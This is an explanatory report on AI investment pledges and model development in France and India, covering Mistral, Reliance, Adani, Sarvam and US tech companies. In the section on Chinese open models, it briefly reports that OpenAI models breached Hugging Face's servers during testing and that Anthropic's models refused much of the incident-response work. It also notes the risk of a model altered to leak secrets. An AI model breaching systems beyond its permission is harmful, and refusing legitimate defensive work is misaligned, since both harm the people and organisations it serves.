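Mistral depends most heavily on the United States for chips. Nvidia designed the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel and those Mistral plans to add next. It is also a shareholder in Mistral and, with the Emirati fund MGX, a partner in the Fouju campus, according to the French grid operator RTE (2026).

Mistral has become less dependent on other companies for cloud computing. Under an early partnership, Microsoft gave it access to Azure to develop its models. In July 2026, Microsoft committed billions of dollars to use computing capacity that Mistral is building in Europe. The new capacity will use thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft was already an investor in Mistral and did not take a new stake.

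The deal gives Mistral a large customer before it has built all the capacity, which should make the expansion easier to finance. It also means that Microsoft, an American hyperscaler, will use some of the computing power that France helped Mistral build. Earlier that month, Mistral had argued that France should reserve its cheap nuclear power for European companies and not sell it to American technology giants, according to Stan (2026), in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*. The deal fits poorly with that argument, though Mistral could answer that a European company will still run the machines, even if Microsoft pays for them.

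### Mistral's position in late 2026

Bergqvist told Reuters that Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026 (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). The company has more than 125 customers, so many of the contracts must be large. Its valuation of about $24 billion makes it the second most valuable private technology company in Europe, but investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, roughly 35 to 40 times as much.

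Mistral released a preview of its latest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. The model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but uses only 49 billion of them at a time. Training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in Mistral's European data centers, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

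Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the company had used a 10 MW cluster in France, a fraction of what its competitors have. This may not have been the cluster from the summit, because Mistral also announced a 10 MW cluster at a Digital Realty site near Paris in June 2026 (Režić, 2026, *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty*).

Large 4 does best at coding. Mistral reports that it scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just ahead of the 40 percent for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. In blind comparisons of code, human graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 percent of cases.

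Mistral's claims about cybersecurity are harder to accept. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but the company's own chart shows it scoring 51 percent on one cybersecurity index, behind Chinese open models from Xiaomi (56 percent) and DeepSeek (57 percent).

Independent tests of general ability also place Large 4 behind the best Chinese open models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the preview the best model from outside the United States and China, but below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Three more weeks of training raised the Terminal-Bench score by 13 percentage points, but the final version scores one point higher than the preview on the firm's general index, 26 compared with 25 (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). Maier (2026), in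 *Le Chonk on the Scales*, calls the model "mid-pack".

The preview also cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) describes this as the preview's biggest flaw. Mistral says the final version is more economical and, on coding tasks, uses 47 percent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) than GLM-5.3.

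Large 4 is still a considerable achievement for a company with so little computing power. The campaign for Mistral has helped give Europe a competitive open model, but it has not closed the gap with the leading American companies.

### Can a champion that depends on Nvidia be sovereign?

In June 2026, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks, as Nolan reported. Mistral's supporters often cite this event, and Bergqvist argued that Europe needs its own AI provider because politics can affect access. But critics of the sovereignty claim can point to the same event, because Washington also controls exports of Nvidia's chips and could block Mistral's next order. French dependence also extends beyond Mistral, as even the country's intelligence service uses software from Palantir, an American company.

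La Clé Publique takes the opposing view. It accepts that the most critical component is American but argues that a country can have technological sovereignty without making every transistor itself, as long as it has enough capacity and enough alternatives to be able to choose. It sees a large difference between importing chips and also having to rent nearly all of one's computing power from a few foreign hyperscalers. Mistral decides where its computing takes place and who can use it, and customers can run its models on their own servers.

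The two sides are partly describing different dangers. Customers can lose access to a closed model overnight, as Anthropic's did. After an export ban, the chips Mistral has already installed would keep working, and so would the models its customers had downloaded. A ban would hurt Mistral over several years, as its chips aged and it could not buy enough new ones to train competitive models. Mistral therefore offers good protection against a sudden loss of access and much less against a long embargo.

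Chinese open models complicate the case for a French champion because they offer the same protection once downloaded. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Hugging Face's staff first tried using Anthropic's models to help them respond, but those models refused much of the work, so they switched to a Chinese open model from Z.ai.

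Stock argues that businesses should still prefer Mistral because Chinese models could become subject to export controls, and because someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Export controls would be a problem for future versions, but by Stock's own reasoning no one can cut off access to weights that are already public. The security concern is more serious, because a customer cannot easily check a model for hidden behavior. But Mistral's platform also offers GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, which suggests the company thinks businesses can safely use a Chinese model on servers that a European company controls.

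## What made up India's $250 billion?

Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance Industries and the Adani Group, pledged about $210 billion of India's $250 billion total. The French government published a list of investors with its total. The closest Indian equivalent is a statement of 2 March 2026, in which the sums add up to only $240 billion. Reliance and Adani planned to spend over seven to ten years, which is inconsistent with the Indian government's early forecast of more than $200 billion within two years.

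### From $70 billion to $250 billion

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced most of the official figures, which rose quickly. In Davos on 21 January 2026, he said that $70 billion of investment in AI infrastructure was confirmed and that he expected another $50 billion within 12 months, according to News On AIR's *World looks at India as a key driver of global innovation* (2026). On 1 February, he said that $90 billion had been announced so far and that he would not be surprised if the total passed $200 billion "in the coming months", according to Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw expects AI and cloud investments to top $200 billion soon* (2026).

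That was the day of the national budget, which gave data centers a long tax holiday. Vaishnaw said the tax holiday would bring in up to $200 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Tax Holiday Could Drive $200 Billion in Data Centre Investments, Says Vaishnaw* (2026). The minister was therefore already using the $200 billion figure two weeks before the summit opened, and he attributed it to tax policy.

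On 17 February, the summit's second day, the government said that more than $200 billion was "likely to flow" into India's AI ecosystem over the next two years (Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026)). Reports disagreed about how firm this was. Business Today (2026) wrote that India had "secured commitments" of up to $200 billion for infrastructure and about $17 billion of venture capital. Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* (2026) called the figure an expectation that also covered hardware, energy and software. The Associated Press's *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) gave a looser deadline of "the next few years". It counted Google's $15 billion, Microsoft's $17.5 billion and Amazon's $35 billion toward the total, which the companies had all announced before the summit.

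Three days later, Vaishnaw said the number was "growing each day" and had already crossed $250 billion for infrastructure, with about $20 billion more from venture capital. Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026) quoted him but elsewhere put the infrastructure pledges at "more than $200 billion". Asianet Newsable's *India gets $250B infra, $20B VC pledges at AI Summit* (2026) added the minister's two figures to get $270 billion.

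The official figure does not seem to have been a running total of announcements. The minister's infrastructure figure rose by only about $50 billion between his two statements, although Reliance announced its plan for about $110 billion in that interval, on 19 February. Either the earlier figure already allowed for Reliance, or both were rough estimates.

### The statement of 2 March

The government's statement after the summit, reprinted in FinTech BizNews' *Rs440Bn To Be Invested Across AI Value Chain* (2026), gave sums for five named investors. For Reliance, the table uses the more exact figure from Mandayam's Reuters list of summit deals.

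| Investor | Country | Sum ($ billion) | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | India | 109.8 | Seven years from 2026 | Data centers and related infrastructure |
| Adani | India | 100 | By 2035 | Data centers |
| Google | US | 15 | Five years | AI hub in Visakhapatnam |
| Lightspeed | US | 10 | None given | Venture capital |
| General Catalyst | US | 5 | Five years | Venture capital |
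| **Total** | | **239.8** | | |

The statement rounded Reliance's pledge to $110 billion, which makes the sum exactly $240 billion. Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) attributed that total to the government, but the reprinted statement says only that India expected "over USD 200 billion", so the press probably calculated the total.

Reliance and Adani account for 87 percent of the $239.8 billion. In France, domestic companies that stated a sum supplied about 3 percent of the total. India's total was far more domestic than France's, but it depended heavily on two family-controlled groups. If either group dropped its plan, the listed money would fall by more than 40 percent. India's total was more than twice France's in dollars, but it came to about $180 for each of India's 1.4 billion people, compared with about $1,650 per person in France.

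Some of the money may appear in the table twice. Adani's plan includes a campus that the company is developing with Google in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. If Adani's $100 billion and Google's $15 billion both include the same part of the campus's cost, the true total is lower. Adani did not explain in its announcement how the partners will divide the cost.

Lightspeed and General Catalyst are venture capital firms that buy stakes in young companies, so meeting their pledges depends on finding enough start-ups worth backing, and little of the money may go into data centers. The government's statement gives no period for Lightspeed's $10 billion and does not specify that all of it is for India.

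Together the two firms pledged $15 billion, less than the $17 billion and $20 billion Vaishnaw cited. The chip company Qualcomm also promised a fund of up to $150 million, according to Vision IAS's *Data centres to subsea cables* (2026), but this barely changes the total.

### What could account for the rest?

The table's $240 billion total includes venture capital, but on 20 February Vaishnaw applied the $250 billion to infrastructure alone. Without the venture capital, the table comes to $224.8 billion, which leaves at least $25 billion of infrastructure unaccounted for.

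Microsoft's $17.5 billion would raise the total to $242.3 billion. Mandayam also lists a computing hub costing more than $2 billion from Yotta, an Indian data center company, and Vision IAS reports that Yotta planned to spend an additional $4 billion in 2026 on 40,000 Nvidia chips. Even if those are separate projects, they would bring the total to only about $248.3 billion. Adding Amazon's $35 billion instead of the Microsoft and Yotta investments would bring it to $259.8 billion, although Amazon's plan covers the general expansion of its Indian business as well as AI.

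The most likely explanation is that the $250 billion combined the new Indian pledges with some or all of the older American ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had promised a total of $67.5 billion, close to the $70 billion that Vaishnaw said in January was confirmed. Adding the $67.5 billion to the Reliance and Adani plans gives about $277 billion, which would fit the minister's statement that the figure had "already crossed" $250 billion.

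Two other deals may have counted toward the $250 billion, but Mandayam's list of company announcements gives no sums for them. Tata Consultancy Services signed up OpenAI as the first customer of its data center business, and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro proposed a venture with Nvidia.

The government's later explanation to Parliament made the figure harder to reconstruct. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told MPs in March that commitments exceeded $250 billion across the AI value chain, including models, hardware and applications, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Vaishnaw had used the same sum for infrastructure alone. Prasada also said that large Indian companies planned to invest "over $100 billion", which is true but odd, since Reliance and Adani alone had pledged twice as much. If the ministry counted only about $100 billion from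 Indian companies, the other $150 billion or so would have to come from other investors, and that is far more than the known foreign pledges.

### Adani's $250 billion and Microsoft's $50 billion

Adani published its own $250 billion figure on 17 February, three days before Vaishnaw used the same number for the whole country. In Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), the group promised to invest $100 billion directly. It expected this to "catalyse" another $150 billion from server manufacturing, electrical equipment, cloud platforms and supporting industries, creating what it called a $250 billion AI infrastructure ecosystem by 2035. The release does not name the investors who would provide the $150 billion.

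Microsoft said in New Delhi that it was on pace to invest $50 billion by 2030 in countries across the Global South. Because of where it was announced, that figure is also easy to mistake for an Indian investment. Microsoft's plan for India was the $17.5 billion it had already announced in 2025.

Reliance's plan and Adani's entire ecosystem add up to almost $360 billion, and Microsoft's $50 billion brings the sum to about $410 billion. Both totals include money that Adani only hopes others will spend, and the larger one also includes Microsoft's spending in other countries.

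### What Reliance said it would build

Mukesh Ambani, Reliance's chairman, announced the group's plan in a speech on 19 February. Reliance and Jio would invest 10 lakh crore rupees, or ₹10 trillion, over seven years, starting in 2026. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026), a transcript of the speech, describes three parts:

- Data centers with several gigawatts of capacity at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, where construction had already started. More than 120 MW would come online in the second half of 2026.
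- Up to 10 GW of surplus green power, mainly from solar farms in Kutch, also in Gujarat, and in the southeastern state of Andhra Pradesh.
- A nationwide layer of edge computing, meaning smaller facilities close to users, connected to Jio's phone network.

The campus would eventually reach 3 GW, according to the trade publication Total Telecom, so the first stage was about 4 percent of the planned capacity.

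Ambani called the money "patient, disciplined, nation-building capital" but did not say where it would come from. Analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley tried to work that out. The Free Press Journal's *Reliance Industries Ltd Pivots To AI With $110 Billion Investment Plan* (2026) reports their estimate that the first gigawatt would cost $12–15 billion, excluding energy. About $7 billion of that would pay for the data center and $5 billion for 250 MW of chips, according to Outlook Business' *Reliance Investments in AI Infra May Top $12-15 bn*. Reliance would lease the other 750 MW to hyperscalers and language model developers.

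At that price, the whole 3 GW campus would cost $36–45 billion, less than half of the $110 billion Ambani promised. If Reliance bought chips for all of it at the same rate, the cost would be about $81 billion. The rest of the pledge would presumably go to solar power, storage and edge computing. As in France, the size of the pledge depends a good deal on who buys the chips and how much of the energy supply counts as AI investment.

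The plan is very large even for Reliance. Spread evenly, it comes to about ₹1.43 trillion a year, nearly equal to the ₹1.44 trillion the entire group spent on capital projects in the year to March 2026, according to Reliance Industries' *Financial Performance and Review*. That spending included oil refining, chemicals and shops, but also new energy and digital services, so part of the AI plan may replace or relabel projects that Reliance would have paid for anyway.

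Reliance could probably afford its plan. Morgan Stanley put the group's operating cash flow at $14–15 billion a year and estimated that Reliance might need to raise another $4–5 billion a year from assets such as its telecoms fiber to avoid spending more cash than it earned. Reliance also had room to borrow, since its net debt of $13.2 billion was about 60 percent of a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Morgan Stanley compared the plan in scale to the telecoms and consumer investments the group had managed between 2014 and 2021. But the analysts relied on estimates from other countries because Reliance had given limited detail.

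Ambani made the pledge in rupees, so its dollar value changes with the exchange rate. The rupee had fallen to about 95 to the dollar by the end of March, which reduced the ₹10 trillion pledge to roughly $105 billion within six weeks of the speech.

### What Adani said it would build

Adani's release describes a "2 GW national data centre" platform that the group would expand to 5 GW. The platform belongs to AdaniConneX, which Adani and the American company EdgeConneX own equally, according to Verdict. Besides the Google campus in Visakhapatnam, the release mentions campuses in Noida, near Delhi, and a partnership with Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune. Adani would also build a second data center for the online retailer Flipkart.

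The power would come largely from Khavda, a renewable energy project with 30 GW planned and more than 10 GW already operating. Adani also promised $55 billion to expand its renewable energy business, including battery storage, and presented this as separate from the $100 billion.

The release does not make clear whether the $100 billion pays for all 5 GW, at $20 billion per gigawatt, or only the additional 3 GW, at about $33 billion per gigawatt. Both figures are above Morgan Stanley's estimate for Reliance, so Adani may intend to buy more of the chips itself. It did promise to reserve a significant share of its AI chips for Indian start-ups and researchers, but gave no number.

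Adani set no date or size for a first stage and did not say how much of the $100 billion would come from its own cash, borrowing or partners. Reliance's plan is easier to check because the company promised a specific amount of capacity in 2026.

Both groups described their data centers as "sovereign", and Ambani argued that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence", but American technology companies are among the most important customers for both plans. In June 2026, Meta agreed to lease a 168 MW data center that Reliance will build at Jamnagar, and the companies said it would serve Meta's global infrastructure (The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026)). Indian ownership gives the country some control over the land, buildings and power, but it does not guarantee computing capacity for Indian developers unless the owners set enough aside.

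### Could $200 billion arrive in two years?

The published plans fall far short of the government's forecast of 17 February. Spread evenly over seven years, Reliance's pledge comes to about $31 billion in the first two. Adani's $100 billion, spread evenly over the nine or ten years to 2035, adds $20–22 billion. The two groups, which account for nearly nine tenths of the listed money, would therefore spend only $50–55 billion in those two years.

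Even a more generous count falls short of the forecast. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would add about $29 billion if they also spent evenly, General Catalyst would add $2 billion, and Lightspeed could conceivably invest its whole $10 billion. That would bring the total to about $93 billion, less than half the forecast. Vaishnaw was speaking of the wider AI ecosystem, so one could also include two years' worth of the $150 billion that Adani expected from other companies, but that would raise the total to only about $125 billion.

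Actual spending is likely to start more slowly than this. Morgan Stanley expected Reliance's investment to be "back-loaded", with most of it in the later years, because companies usually add data center capacity in stages.

The forecast makes more sense if "flow" meant new commitments, which companies can announce long before they spend anything. The Press Information Bureau's text does not distinguish commitments from spending. When Vaishnaw raised the figure to $250 billion on 20 February, reports of his remarks no longer mentioned a two-year deadline.

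## Which Indian AI companies did the government showcase?

The Indian government mainly showcased Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a government-backed research consortium centered on the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Both launched language models at the summit. Sarvam's models score below most foreign open models of similar size in independent tests, but well ahead in Indian languages in Sarvam's own tests. The IndiaAI Mission, a public program, supports both developers. Its five-year budget is about 1 percent of what Reliance alone pledged for data centers and energy.

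### How the IndiaAI Mission supports developers

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, or about $1.2 billion. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes the original plan as a shared pool of at least 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. By the summit the pool had more than 38,000, and Vaishnaw announced another 20,000. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the rent.

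In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology ministry asked developers for proposals to build Indian models, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. It had received 506 by the end of April. It first chose Sarvam, to build an open model with 120 billion parameters that would help people use public services (*IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*). It then chose the start-ups Gnani.AI, Gan AI and Soket. By July 2026, the IndiaAI Mission was backing 20 models, 12 large and 8 small (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

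Start-ups, universities and public bodies can all apply for chips through an online portal. According to Singh (2026) in *India's AI compute race*, officials consider whether the applicant is eligible, how many hours it wants and how much subsidy it needs, and review large requests more closely. The advertised price is about ₹65 per chip per hour, roughly 70 US cents.

Accounts of the subsidy for model developers differ. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) puts it at up to 25 percent of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar says that about 20 start-ups received a 40 percent discount. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission* had earlier cited an unnamed person familiar with the plan as saying that model developers would pay nothing. Kumar's figure probably best reflects what developers received, since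 Sarvam was a recipient and 40 percent was also the general rate the government announced in January 2025.

In return, developers must meet milestones to receive each installment, and the state may take shares, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*. Sarvam gave the government debentures, a form of debt, that must convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* cites an Economic Times report that the state would own 1–2 percent of the company. At Sarvam's June 2026 valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15–30 million.

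Most of the mission's subsidies go to a few developers, although the government describes the mission as a way to "democratise" AI. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals for model developers accounted for ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion in subsidies, or 83 percent. Researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 percent, and some researchers got ₹18.

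### Sarvam's two language models

Sarvam launched its 30- and 105-billion-parameter models at the summit on 18 February, as Padmanabhan (2026) reported in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*. On 5 March, it released the weights of the larger model under a license that lets anyone use and modify them, according to Vultr's *Sarvam 105b*.

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, meaning they contain many small sub-networks but use only a few for each token. The larger model uses about 10 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is much cheaper to run than its full size suggests. Sarvam had based an earlier model on Mistral Small, made by the French champion, but it trained the new ones from scratch in India. The mission provided the chips, Yotta provided data center support, and Nvidia provided technical help (CIOL's *Sarvam launches open-weight AI models built for multilingual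 India*).

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that Sarvam 105B scored 90.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ahead of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B (90.0) and China's GLM-4.5-Air (87.3). But on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, it scored 45.0 percent, behind gpt-oss-120B (50.6) and GLM-4.5-Air (57.6).

Independent results were less favorable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives these scores on the firm's general index as of April 2026:

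| Size class | Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120B | US | 33 |
| | Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| | GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| | INTELLECT-3 | US | 22 |
| | **Sarvam 105B** | India | 18 |
| About 30 billion parameters | GLM-4.7-Flash | China | 30 |
| | Nemotron Cascade 2 | US | 28 |
| | Qwen3 30B | China | 22 |
| | Qwen3 32B | China | 17 |
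| | **Sarvam 30B** | India | 12 |

Sarvam 30B uses fewer parameters per token than the other models in its class, which puts it at some disadvantage. Sarvam 105B did better than GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. Its worst results were in coding, where it completed 1.5 percent of a set of hard terminal tasks, compared with 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air. Both Sarvam models also tended to guess when they lacked a fact.

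Sarvam's comparison looks better partly because of the tests it includes. Good models now score around 90 percent on MMLU, so the test barely distinguishes them.

### The test in Indian languages

Sarvam's main selling point is Indian languages, and it built its own test for them. Its staff wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 for general conversation and 20 each for science, mathematics and coding, and had them translated into India's 22 official languages. Each translation appeared in both the language's native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 percent of the comparisons on average, and 84 percent in the technical subjects.

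The design is sensible, and Sarvam published the prompts so others can repeat the test. The main weakness is that Sarvam chose both the prompts and the criteria. Two of the four criteria measure how good the style is in the language, so a fluent but wrong answer could still do fairly well. Still, a 90 percent win rate is too high to dismiss.

Many foreign models split Indian words into more tokens than English words, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Sarvam AI also designed its system to use fewer tokens per word, with the largest reductions in less common languages such as Odia and Santali.

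At the summit, the Press Information Bureau claimed that many Indian models "have been rated better across multiple parameters" than leading international systems. It did not name the tests or the foreign systems. The claim is defensible for Sarvam's models in Indian languages and on some agentic tasks, but not for general ability.

### Smart glasses, Param2 and speech

Sarvam also brought its first hardware product, a pair of smart glasses called Kaze, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi tried on at the expo. This was good publicity for the start-up, as Macron's television appeal was for Mistral, but it doesn't show how well the glasses work.

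BharatGen launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that covers all 22 official languages and handles more than text. It is about a sixth the size of Sarvam's larger model. The consortium had previously released a much smaller model, Param-1, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Extend IndiaAI Incentives to 8 Homegrown Foundational-Model Teams*. The government's claim about international comparisons presumably covered Param2 too, but the claim can't be judged without scores.

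Several supported developers work on speech, which matters in India because many people there find talking easier than typing. Sarvam announced new models for transcribing and generating speech in Indian languages. Vaishnaw later named Gnani.AI's speech-to-speech model in Parliament as one of the mission's notable projects.

Most of the backed models were not ready for the summit. *From Proposals to Products*, by the Indian think tank IMPRI, reports that three of the 20 had launched publicly by February 2026, about ten months after the first selection. IMPRI calls this strong progress, which is fair given how little time the developers had.

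### The robot dog

On 18 February, a representative of Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, presented a robot dog at the university's stand as an Indian development. Social media users recognized it as the Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree sells. Vaishnaw had already shared a video of the robot in a post that was later deleted.

The authorities told the university to vacate its stall. S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's top civil servant, said the government did not want exhibitors to show items that were not their own. The university apologized, describing its representative as "ill-informed" and not authorized to speak to the press. The opposition Congress party used the affair to attack the government.

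The expo had more than 300 exhibitors, and the organizers evidently did not check all their claims in advance. The minister's post suggests that officials were keen to promote inventions as Indian before checking where they came from. But a university passing off a purchased robot as its own has little bearing on the language models. Anyone can download Sarvam's weights and examine them, as Artificial Analysis did.

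### Sarvam and BharatGen since February

Sarvam has grown quickly. In June 2026 it raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, about a sixteenth of Mistral's valuation later that year. HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, provided $150 million of it. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) reported that the company's voice agents handled more than two million conversations a day and had collected data from 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry. The Indian government is therefore both a sponsor and a customer, as in France.

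In July, Sarvam launched new models of 7 and 70 billion parameters and a platform on which banks, public bodies and start-ups can adapt its models (ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026)). By the end of August it was planning a trillion-parameter model within six months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). The model would be about as large as Mistral Large 4.

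On 16 November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that lets businesses use AI models running on chips in India. Six of the eight models were Chinese, as Bordoloi (2026) noted in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*. The other two came from Sarvam and Google. The next day, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, had warned about dependence on foreign AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) calls Sarvam the "poster child" of India's AI push.

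Critics objected that a publicly supported company was selling Chinese technology. Kumar replied that Sarvam had obtained the chips for Token Factory privately and that the earlier subsidy had gone to cloud providers, not to Sarvam (Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). The government also denied any misuse and distinguished the commercial service from the model development it had funded, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

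If Kumar is right about the chips, public money did not pay directly for hosting Chinese models. It did lower Sarvam's training costs, which left the company more to spend on everything else. Bordoloi defends the service as a practical way to earn money while Sarvam works on better models. Mistral also offers a Chinese model on its platform. It is more awkward for the government that Sarvam evidently expects many Indian businesses to prefer Chinese models to its own.

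On 22 November, Sarvam released an improved version of its 105-billion-parameter model. In the company's internal tests, it averaged 73.9 across eight benchmarks for conversational agents, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). Both American models are lightweight and inexpensive, and far less capable than their developers' best. Sarvam charges ₹25 per million output tokens (about $0.26 at the late March exchange rate), while Google charges $0.85.

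BharatGen has had a quieter year. In July, Vaishnaw named its multilingual models in Parliament, alongside those of Sarvam and Gnani.AI. The government's stated plan for the consortium includes models with trillions of parameters, but Param2 is still far smaller.

### Several developers or one champion?

France put most of its effort into one company that competes internationally. India spread its support across about 20 projects and left the largest investments to conglomerates such as Reliance and Adani. India said it aimed more for low cost and wide language coverage than for matching the leading American models.

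This approach suits India, which has 22 official languages and very price-sensitive consumers. OpenAI charges less than $5 a month there, according to 凤凰网. Many businesses also don't need their own new model. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant whom Singh interviewed, said that more than 60 percent of start-ups asking for subsidized chips wanted to run existing models on them. Bordoloi compares this with the early internet, when India built a large services industry on technology that others had invented. Supporting several developers also protects the program if one fails.

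The Indian government avoided choosing a single AI champion, but investors have brought the country closer to having one. Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million that investors put into start-ups building AI for Indian languages in 2026, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026).

Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, also thinks the government should concentrate its support. He told Singh that the subsidized chips should go to "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much in advanced models. The subsidies for model developers are small. They total ₹10.58 billion (about $110 million), less than a seventh of what Mistral borrowed for chips at a single site.

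The number of chips is less of a problem. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips, and India's pool has more than nine times as many. But Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said much of the pool was better suited to running models than to training the most advanced ones. Kate complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which can interrupt longer jobs. Some of the capacity may also go abroad, since suppliers were likely to offer it to global companies, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The 20,000 extra chips announced at the summit would not alone solve these problems.

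Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object in principle to subsidizing selected companies. They argue that an AI industry also needs firms that make chips, security products and applications, and that committees are a poor way to distribute a scarce resource. But they accept that supporting Indian models is a legitimate national priority.

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues for spending the mission's computing subsidies on data instead. The subsidies take more than 40 percent of the budget, yet computing gets cheaper every year without India's help. No foreign company has the same reason as India to collect good text and recordings in dozens of Indian languages. The argument is persuasive if the goal is language coverage, where Sarvam already does well. More Odia or Santali text would improve coding much less. Sarvam's models trailed furthest in coding in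 April, and catching up would probably take more computing power as well.

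## Did US technology companies time their investments to the summits?

The largest US technology companies mostly did not time their investments to the summits. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged $67.5 billion in India before the New Delhi summit opened, and Amazon's share of the Paris total came from a plan that began in 2017. Other American companies did save announcements for the summits. In Paris, they were mainly property and investment firms. In New Delhi, most of the new announcements were partnerships with Indian companies, with no sum stated.

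### New, enlarged and restated plans

The table sorts the main American items by the date of their first announcement. A restated item was already public in full, an enlarged one adds to an older plan, and a new one has no known earlier announcement.

| Summit | US company | Size | First announcement | Status at the summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Amazon | €6 billion | By May 2024, for a plan running from 2017 | Restated |
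| Paris | Microsoft | €4 billion | May 2024 | Restated, outside the €109 billion |
| Paris | Digital Realty | up to €6 billion | Program under way since 2020 | Enlarged |
| Paris | Equinix | €0.63 billion | 2022 plan | Enlarged or restated (accounts differ) |
| Paris | Apollo | up to €5 billion | February 2025 | New |
| Paris | Prologis | €3.5 billion | February 2025 | New |
| New Delhi | Amazon | $35 billion | December 2025 | Restated |
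| New Delhi | Microsoft | $17.5 billion | December 2025 | Restated |
| New Delhi | Google | $15 billion | October 2025 | Restated |
| New Delhi | Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South | February 2026 | New total that includes the $17.5 billion |
| New Delhi | Blackstone and others, in Neysa | $0.6 billion | February 2026 | New |
| New Delhi | AMD, with Tata | up to 200 MW | Earlier partnership | Enlarged |
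| New Delhi | OpenAI, with Tata | 100 MW, rising to 1 GW | February 2026 | New |
| New Delhi | Nvidia, with Larsen & Toubro | about 1 GW | February 2026 | New, but only proposed |
| New Delhi | Anthropic, with Infosys | no sum | February 2026 | New |

About €10 billion of the €21 billion in American money in the Paris total was new. That counts the Apollo and Prologis pledges, Equinix's €630 million and the extra €1 billion that Digital Realty was considering. The trade site BeBeez called several of the Paris announcements "reheated versions of previously unveiled schemes" but added that plenty of the money was new.

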